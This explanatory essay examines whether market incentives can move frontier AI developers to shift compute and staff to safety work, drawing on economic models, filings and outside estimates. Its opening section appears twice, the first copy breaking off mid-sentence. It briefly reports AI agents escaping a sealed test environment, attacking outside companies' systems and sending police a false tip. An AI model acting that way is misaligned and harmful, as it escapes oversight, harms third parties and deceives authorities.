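# Whether incentives alone can move AI developers to divert compute and staff to safety work

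## What it means to divert compute and staff to safety

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In any one quarter, it has a roughly fixed amount of compute, meaning chips and time on them, for training, testing and running AI systems. Some of that compute goes to capability work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, and some runs finished models for paying customers. The rest goes to safety work, which is research and engineering meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Chip time used for an alignment experiment (a test of whether a training method makes a model pursue the goals its developers intended) is therefore unavailable for training runs, capability experiments or customers. Economists, policy researchers and the developers themselves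 disagree about whether ordinary business incentives will shift enough chips, money and people to safety, or whether governments will have to require it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of where a developer should find more compute for safety research. A hypothetical developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and wants to double the safety portion to 10 percent. If it takes the compute from customers, they lose a ninth of the chips that serve them, but new models still arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, that portion falls from 50 to 45 percent. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so research would slow to √(45/50), or about 95 percent of its original pace. In the model,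 which source is cheaper depends on what happens to the research chips once the period of rapid development ends. If they can serve customers at once, each month of delay is expensive, and the developer should take compute from customers first. If they can't, it should take some from capability research too.

OpenAI has made a trade of this kind in the other direction. When an image generator that it launched in March 2025 drew more users than its chips could serve, the company moved "a bunch of compute from research" to customers, in the words of its president, Greg Brockman, whom Gizmodo quoted. He called it "sacrificing the future for the present". To 

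## What it means to divert compute and staff to safety

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In any one quarter, it has a roughly fixed amount of compute, meaning the chips, and time on them, that it uses to train, test and run AI systems. Some of that compute goes to capability work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, and some goes to running finished models for paying customers. The rest goes to safety work, which is research and engineering meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Chip time used for an alignment experiment (a test of whether some training method makes a model pursue the goals its developers intended) therefore can't be used for capability work or for customers. Economists, policy researchers and developers disagree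 about whether ordinary business incentives will shift enough chips, money and people towards safety or governments will have to require it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of this choice. A hypothetical developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and wants to double the safety share to 10 percent. If the extra compute comes from customers, they lose a ninth of the chips that serve them, but new models still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, that research loses a tenth of its compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so it would fall to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its old level. In the model, where the compute should come from depends on whether the research chips can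 serve customers as soon as the period of rapid development ends. If they can, each month of delay is expensive and customers should give up compute first. If they can't, capability research should give up some too.

In March 2025, OpenAI launched an image generator that drew more users than the company's chips could serve. To serve them, OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute from research", Gizmodo quoted its president, Greg Brockman, as saying. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told taekim that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute.

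### Compute, money and people

Developers buy chips early, so their stock is nearly fixed in the short run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the contracts in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic links its current revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. It has leased chips from Broadcom for five years at about $161 billion, a commitment it can end only on default, and it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can cancel a contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Totals depend on what is counted, ranging from the figure in the title of Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) to the roughly $800 billion that Tom's Hardware adds up. A developer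 that runs short can still rent chips for a few months, but at a higher price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that rental prices had risen about 30 percent for the year by May 2026.

Under these contracts, Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of its planned spending or would owe it regardless of use, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Moving a thousand chips from a training run to a safety experiment therefore adds nothing to the bill, though the company gives up the revenue or progress those chips would have brought. But the customers who are supposed to cover the bill can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company with fixed bills and customers who can leave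 has good reason to keep its chips on work that earns money or soon will.

Budget is a separate resource, although most of it goes to compute. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute bill, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. So the main pool that safety work at Anthropic could draw from is research. Managers can move money between budget lines in an afternoon, but buying chips or hiring experts with it takes longer.

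Skilled researchers are scarce. When Meta was rebuilding its frontier research, Mark Zuckerberg offered some of them enormous pay and hand-delivered soup to them, Epoch AI recounts. Such offers move researchers between companies without adding to their total number. Researchers are also of limited use without chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page describes a cluster of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that the centre lends free of charge. It does so because useful safety research often needs cutting-edge models, which many researchers outside the companies cannot afford to run. By comparison, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a newer and faster chip. Chips are likewise of limited use without people who know which experiments are worth running, so a plan that moves only one of these resources can easily stall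 for lack of the others.

### What counts as safety work

Safety work usually includes alignment, interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it produces what it does), dangerous-capability testing, monitoring, safeguards and security. Monitoring is a clear example, and it uses a lot of compute. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that figure from OpenAI. A month earlier, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed-off test environment and attacked outside companies' systems. If the overhead applied to every job, work that used to take 100 chip-hours would take 120, and a sixth of all chips would be used for monitoring.

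Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, is also a clear case of diverting compute and staff to safety. Customers don't pay for the test, and a bad result means delay or extra safeguards. In 2025, several companies added such safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out the danger.

Training a model to follow instructions is harder to classify as safety or product work. After its first round of training, a model predicts the next word in a text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Further training closes part of that gap. It makes the model less likely to do something nobody wanted and turns it into a product people will buy, so a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for it. A sensible test is whether the developer would have done the work anyway to increase sales.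 Outsiders can rarely tell, so a developer could relabel ordinary product work as safety.

The safety share is the fraction of a developer's research compute, budget or staff that goes to safety work, and the three fractions can differ widely. Thirty interpretability researchers running modest experiments raise the staff share but barely change the compute share, while a monitoring system does the reverse. The compute share also depends on which compute is counted. In Gan's scenario, safety gets 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for publication, including compute allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's own figure, about 6 percent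 of research compute for one week in July 2026.

### Why a developer may spend too little

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If an AI system causes a serious accident, its developer suffers part of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, and other people suffer the rest. But the developer keeps all of any lead it gains over its rivals by skipping precautions.

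Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat this as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when a system lets people make fake intimate images, the harm to victims is not part of the cost of developing the product. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. Governments face a similar trade-off when they believe that other countries are not slowing down. Liability law could in principle make companies pay for such harms, but responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and they consider it uncertain whether existing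 law can cope. They hedge their claims throughout ("may", "can") and describe the direction of the incentive but don't estimate its size.

A little algebra shows what the size would depend on. Let *c* be the cost of a safety measure, *L* the value of the lead that the developer loses by taking it, *H* the total harm of an accident, *p* the amount by which the measure lowers the accident's probability, and *a* the fraction of the harm that the developer itself would bear. A developer that cares only about profit takes the measure if

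*c* + *L* < *a* × *p* × *H*

A safety measure benefits society roughly when its cost, *c*, is less than *p* × *H*, the reduction in the chance of an accident times the harm it would cause. The developer's lost lead matters little in this calculation because other companies gain most of it. In an invented example, a measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand, so it is worth $100 million to society. The developer would bear a fifth of the harm, so the measure is worth only $20 million to it, and it would also lose $30 million in sales to faster rivals. It would therefore decline the measure, even with a subsidy covering the full $50 million, because the lost sales alone exceed its benefit. Full liability would make the measure worthwhile for the developer, provided it could pay the damages.

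Real developers are not pure profit-maximisers, and one has made this part of its legal form. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. In a sense, this raises *a* by charter, but by no fixed amount, and a duty to balance is compatible with almost any safety share.

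### The ladder of instruments

Each way of changing the developer's choice takes a little more of that choice out of its hands.

| Instrument | What it is | Who decides the allocation | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market pressure | Demands from customers, investors and staff | The developer | It may lose sales, funding or people |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise that no law enforces as such | The developer, which sets its own promise | Critics complain and trust may suffer |
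| Public incentive | A government measure that changes the cost or reward of safety work, such as a tax credit, a subsidy or liability | The developer, at new prices | It forgoes the money, or pays for harm it causes |
| Binding rule | A legal duty to spend a minimum, meet a standard or pass a test | The law sets a floor; the developer decides the rest | It faces a penalty |
| Mobilisation | A regime in which government decides what scarce facilities, materials and people are used for | The government | The government can compel it |

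In practice, voluntary and binding measures overlap. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, most of them voluntary. The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but it exists to help companies comply with a binding law. Binding rules don't always affect how developers allocate compute and staff. California's SB 53 requires developers to share some information about risks, which a company can do without shifting any compute to safety.

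Proposals for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, are also hard to place on the ladder. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. They were particularly worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research and, once a developer crosses one, using incentives to move compute and talent elsewhere. Those resources could go to safety research or protection for society at large, but they could equally go to serving customers and building new applications. Such pacing might slow capability work considerably without adding anything to safety work.

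There are four main positions on how far government should go to move compute and staff to safety work. Those who trust markets and reputation hold that customers, investors and staff already penalise carelessness, and that public pledges turn this pressure into steady spending on safety. Advocates of public incentives think developers respond well enough to costs and rewards but face the wrong ones, which credits, subsidies and liability can correct while leaving the choice to the company. Supporters of binding rules worry that a rival will turn down the reward and race ahead, and think only a legal duty on every developer removes the advantage of skimping on safety. Proponents of mobilisation expect the danger to arrive before prices or penalties can shift chips and people, and want government to assign them directly, as it did with factories and materials in wartime.

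## How much developers give to safety now

Developers rarely publish the share of their resources that goes to safety. Anthropic is an exception, with a figure of about 6 percent of research compute for one week of July 2026. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give safety work 20 percent of the compute it had at the time was a target, not a measurement. Outsiders otherwise have to estimate the share from accounts, job advertisements, publications and questionnaires, most of which companies produce for other reasons.

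### Money

The most detailed public breakdown of developers' spending comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. It covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts to list their shares in January 2026. Epoch sorts each company's expenses into research compute, compute for inference (running finished models for users), staff and everything else.

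| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

Epoch took its figures for the Chinese companies from their listing documents, but had to reconstruct Anthropic's from reports in The Information, a technology news site. In December 2025 Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information reported training costs of $4.1 billion, all of which Epoch counted as research compute. A reported gross margin of 40 percent means serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Subtracting both amounts from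 total expenses leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

Epoch's total was about $3 billion below the $12.65 billion in operating expenses that Reuters later reported from Anthropic's own accounts. Epoch's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, fairly close to the $7.33 billion in the accounts. Most of the error was in non-compute expenses, which were $5.3 billion rather than the $2.9 billion in Epoch's reconstruction. Accounting may explain part of this gap, because Epoch started from a loss that leaves out depreciation.

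Even perfect accounts of this kind wouldn't show what share of spending goes to safety, because Epoch sorts spending by what a company bought, and every category includes some safety work. An alignment experiment counts as research compute. A filter that screens customers' requests for help with weapons counts as inference compute, and its designers' pay counts as staff costs. Epoch's table therefore has no line for safety at any of the three companies.

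### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The company would be the first standalone frontier AI developer to list its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The prospectus lists its main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, together with capability work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, according to Tom's Hardware. The prospectus shows that fees to cloud companies and other partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but it does not give a figure for interpretability spending.

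Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A measure of safety effort based only on spending would miss the revenue and progress lost to such a delay. Anthropic also warns investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Such a warning protects the company legally but doesn't commit it to any particular level of testing.

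After a close reading of Anthropic's S-1, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That is plausible, since a company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business. When it talks to regulators or to researchers it hopes to hire, it has reason to play up that willingness instead. Its descriptions of its own willingness are therefore weak evidence in both settings.

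The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic wants these trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust affects who would settle a dispute over the safety budget, but it doesn't set the amount.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It announced in June 2026 that it had filed papers for a stock market listing (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), but the filing is confidential, and OpenAI has since postponed the listing to 2027.

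Anthropic's spending on safety compute can be estimated roughly, but only with very strong assumptions. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. If safety took 6 percent of that, Anthropic spent about $360 million on it. The true amount could be far from this, because Anthropic's percentage covers a single week and its definition of research compute may leave out some of what Tom's Hardware counts. Still, $360 million is more than Z.ai spent on everything in the first half of 2025. A small share of a large developer's budget can pay for more experiments than a small developer's whole budget, so ranking developers by safety share may give a very different order from ranking them by amount.

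The amounts also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Any dollar figure for safety from early 2026 was therefore out of date by autumn, even if safety's share of spending stayed the same.

### Staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, Olson (2026) wrote that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Long-haul airliners typically seat between 250 and 400 people, which suggests a total of a few hundred. Olson calls the estimate rough, and the total depends on who is counted. Security engineers and the staff who investigate misuse do safety work in the broad sense, and including them could raise it a good deal. But the contrast she draws with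 the money going into more powerful systems would hold even if the count were two or three times as high.

Payroll costs alone don't explain why the teams are small. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that OpenAI was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Three hundred people at the midpoint of that range would cost $111 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two or three days in the first half of 2026. Share grants can add a lot to base pay, but even at several times the salary, these researchers would cost far less than the compute. A developer that assigns a good engineer to safety mainly gives up whatever that engineer would otherwise have built.

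Job advertisements give a more systematic view of staffing, though they measure open roles rather than existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. Roles in sales and in supporting customer adoption, which they group as "go-to-market", made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

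The job-listing figures have no category for safety, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on hiring for safety research. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its listings, so it had about 700 openings in all, including about 50 in research. Even if every research opening had been for safety, there would have been only about 50, compared with nearly 200 for go-to-market roles. Some safety jobs, such as those in security, probably fall outside research, so total safety hiring could have been higher.

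Denain and Hutcheson warn against reading vacancies as staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one advertisement for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or to none. Percentages can also mislead. If a company's product suddenly sells and it advertises for many salespeople, research can shrink as a share of openings even while the safety team grows. Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which it updated on 25 November 2026. Researchers could use it to track safety vacancies by job title over time and learn about the companies' hiring plans, but they would still need payroll records to find out how many people do the work.

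### Publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counted developers' publications. Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, then estimated from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title with a 60 percent chance of being about safety counted as a full safety publication. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

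The curve rose for OpenAI and, slightly, for Google DeepMind. It fell for Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend". Finke suggests that someone judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

These curves are based on few publications. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year, so one more or one fewer post about safety changes a year's share by 6 percentage points. OpenAI averages about 6 posts a year, so a single post changes its share by 17 points. Finke acknowledges that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which makes ranking them uncertain.

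More data would help with that, but publications would still be a skewed sample of research. Commenters on Finke's cross-post pointed out that frontier developers keep most of their work on improving language models secret, while they publish safety research more freely. Suppose a company puts 10 percent of its research effort into safety, and publishes half of its safety work and one twentieth of its capability work. Safety would then make up 53 percent of its publications. If the company started publishing less of its capability work, that share would rise even if it still put 10 percent of its effort into safety.

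Other distortions affect some companies more than others. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't read, so the study undercounts its safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. Finke adds that safety researchers there describe difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, though Finke bases this on personal acquaintance. Finke also suggests that the fall at Anthropic may only reflect more posts from the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool.

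Finke's method also counts a short post and a year's work by thirty people as one publication each. Finke proposes using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to a staff share but still wouldn't measure how much compute the work used. The study is most useful as a record of what companies choose to show the public, and Finke acknowledges that its connection to the underlying safety share is doubtful.

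### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of the exercise. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

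The area closest to safety effort is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and control of models, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It credits Z.ai with some safety research built into products, a kind of work that is hard to separate from ordinary product development.

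These grades depend heavily on whether the reviewers think a company's methods will work. The panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and questioned interpretability and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A developer could double its interpretability team and get the same grade from a reviewer who holds that view. A company with a large safety budget could therefore get a low grade, and the index gives no estimate of the share of resources any company devotes to safety.

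Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing policies and nine were about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Reviewers had only public material on the four companies that did not answer, so they may have missed unpublicized work. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's grade.

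The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, Axios notes, and several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so they can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The panel's outlook probably lowers all the grades, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than the grades themselves, though Mistral's complaint and the companies that did not answer are reasons for some caution about the ranking too.

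### No audited safety share

No developer publishes an audited safety share of its compute, budget or staff. Anthropic calculated its 6 percent figure itself, using its own definition of safety. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and has no prospectus of its own. Outsiders also lack multi-year figures for any frontier developer. This gap matters more than the missing total, because without those figures outsiders can't check whether a pledge, a subsidy or a law changed anything.

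When a developer grows quickly, a cut in safety's share of its compute can look like an increase in effort. Anthropic's compute spending went from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer with the same spending had cut safety from 20 percent of its compute to 5 percent over that period, its yearly spending on safety compute would still have grown from about $87 million to about $2 billion, and it could truthfully announce a more than twentyfold increase.

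## The case that markets and reputation are enough

At a Salesforce conference in September 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued that AI is hardware and software that people build, so making it safe is a job for engineers, not lawmakers, according to Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026). He said a company that isn't confident in a product should hold it back until it has something the market will appreciate. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying, "The market forces are already there."

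Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument the same day. He expects trust and alignment to distinguish AI products, and predicts that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He also counts legal liability among developers' reasons to train models safely, and thinks a larger network of independent evaluators might help, according to Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia*. Sam Altman of OpenAI is further from Huang's position. He favours a "lighter touch regulatory stance", quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), but he has also welcomed federal safety standards.

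In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the number one threat to start-ups. Their firm organised events at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026, where founders and investors welcomed President Trump's preference for letting the industry police itself. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, they liked the policy because a hands-off government would mean higher profits for companies that build AI for defence and security. That reason is not evidence that the policy makes AI safer.

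The better argument against regulation is that few engineers know how to test a frontier model, and complying with a law would take up their time. If the law names a particular test, they must keep running it even after they have found a better one. In the Czech commentary *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*, Kinský adds that large developers can absorb the cost of lawyers, safety departments and outside audits, while each new requirement is another fixed cost for a small developer. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $50 million one.

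### What customers, critics, staff and investors pay for

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to handle refunds. If the agent sends money to people who never bought anything, the retailer complains and eventually moves to a rival product. The developer sees the lost revenue and assigns staff and compute to fixing the fault. This kind of customer demand funds work on training models to follow instructions, monitoring what agents do, and protecting customers' data. Much of this work is hard to distinguish from product development. People who hold this position would agree, since they think making a product safe and selling it largely require the same work.

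Customers have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The retailer's refunds work equally well with or without those tests, and a safeguard that wrongly blocks ordinary requests makes the product worse. A strong commercial incentive also does not guarantee competence. Infobae gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company with strong reasons to avoid failures, whose faulty software grounded thousands of flights in 2024.

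Reputation also puts pressure on developers to prevent harms that customers don't suffer. When a company's agents break into someone else's computers, the public and future customers may trust it less, so it has reason to prevent another break-in and to be open about the first. Kinský notes that OpenAI has promised regular reports on cases in which its systems behave unexpectedly or break rules. In October 2026, Anthropic volunteered that its agents had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

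Market and reputational pressure mostly rewards work that outsiders can see, such as published tests and incident reports. If nobody outside knows about a fault, hiding it may be cheaper than fixing it. Khan's *Slippery slop* gives the example of Meta, which began setting up its own oversight around 2018. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. According to Infobae, Meta has since paid $18 billion to settle a case over harm to minors, a penalty that came from a lawsuit rather than from customers leaving.

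Staff are the group most likely to get long-term research funded. A researcher who resigns takes knowledge elsewhere and may discourage others from applying. A developer therefore has reason to fund alignment and interpretability research that no customer would pay for, in order to keep such people. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of the danger to humanity, and the heads of several rival developers then called for slower development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The resignation's influence is uncertain. The Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) suggests only that it may have been the latest trigger, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

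Staff can apply this pressure only while they are hard to replace. According to the Los Angeles Times column, black lung, a disease of coal miners, was known by the mid-19th century, but there were no federal rules on coal dust until 1969. Mine owners could presumably replace miners more easily than they could remove the dust. Frontier researchers are much harder to replace, but automated AI research would weaken their position because developers would need fewer people. Developers can also resist this pressure. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, who said that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

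Investors matter most before a share listing, when a scandal can lower the price at which a company sells its shares. The company therefore has reason to pay for security, internal controls and measures against accidents that could lead to lawsuits. OpenAI said it was holding off on its listing while it continued its safety efforts. KSL reports that some critics suspected the September calls for a slowdown were meant to please investors. If they were right, the companies at least believed that investors reward caution.

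But investors also pay for growth. Financial Express argues that companies can't credibly police a race when their valuations depend on staying ahead. It reports that five of the largest cloud companies issued about $35 billion of debt a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $170 billion in 2026 by mid-September. Lenders expect repayment, which makes delay more expensive. Huang calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. Altman, whose company has to fund both, wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs" and would slow progress, but he thought they were well worth it.

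### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or incurs a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

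The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains separately with the provider over an access fee and decides how much more safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. Tsoy solves this game backwards from the last step, because each company anticipates how the others will respond to its choices.

More safety data means fewer accidents, but with diminishing returns. An agency's cost per booking is

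base cost + *b* / *S*^β

where *S* is the total amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce, and β determines how quickly it falls. The agency adds data until the next piece would cost more than it saves. If β is 1, this happens at

*S* = √(*b* × *A* / λ)

where λ is the price of a piece of data and *A* measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per booking rises.

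Competing agencies have more reason to spend on safety than they would if they acted together. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of its new customers come from rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency and not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, *A* is therefore larger for a single agency than for the industry acting together, by a factor of

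(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With four agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2. Each agency then uses √2 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit, or about 41 percent more.

That is still about 6 percent less than the amount that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, the sum of consumers' gains from their purchases and the industry's profit. With ten agencies, the amount of safety data would be above that level. But competition also reduces each agency's sales, which gives it less reason to spend on safety. Adding competitors can therefore reduce the absolute amount of safety data even while that amount exceeds the industry's optimum.

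The provider has a weaker incentive because it earns money from safety only through its fees. A safer model is worth more to an agency, but the provider pays the full cost of training and gets only part of the gain when the two bargain. Suppose it gets half, the agencies pay by subscription, and the usefulness of its general data for their work rises with the square root of the amount. Then, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each bargains alone.

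This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies do some training, they top up the provider's contribution to the same total *S*, but they waste money because each one repeats work the provider could have done once. If there are many agencies, though, the provider may do all the training, and its choice then determines how safe the chatbots are. The agencies will also pay for the chance to win customers from each other, which partly makes up for the provider's weak incentive, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

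Fines for accidents raise *b*. In the example, doubling *b* increases safety data by 41 percent but lowers profits. A subsidy that halves λ, the agencies' price of data, has the same effect on safety and raises profits, but taxpayers pay for it. If the provider does all the training, the subsidy has to go to the provider instead.

A minimum standard for finished chatbots changes nothing if the agencies would meet it anyway. A higher standard makes the chatbots safer, but a very strict one may lead agencies to give them up. A minimum standard for the provider's model has a weaker effect on safety because, until it exceeds the total that the agencies want, they cut their own training by as much as the provider adds. Splitting existing liability between the agencies and the provider doesn't change safety, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees.

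Tsoy expects competition between providers to lower fees without changing these safety levels. Agencies that use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would generally have less safety data because they get no extra training from a provider.

The model supports Huang's position only for everyday errors, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The model's measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Safety training in the model never delays a product or makes it less useful, so no company loses a lead over its rivals by being careful. The agencies also do much of the training, so the market could work as Tsoy describes without a frontier developer moving any research compute to safety.

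### Harms that don't reach the company

Market pressure is weakest when the victims aren't customers. The Los Angeles Times column describes how hydraulic miners in 19th-century California washed away hillsides with jets of water to expose gold. The practice devastated the Sacramento Valley before a court order effectively ended it in 1884. Buyers got the same gold whatever happened to the valley, so they had little reason to demand a safer method.

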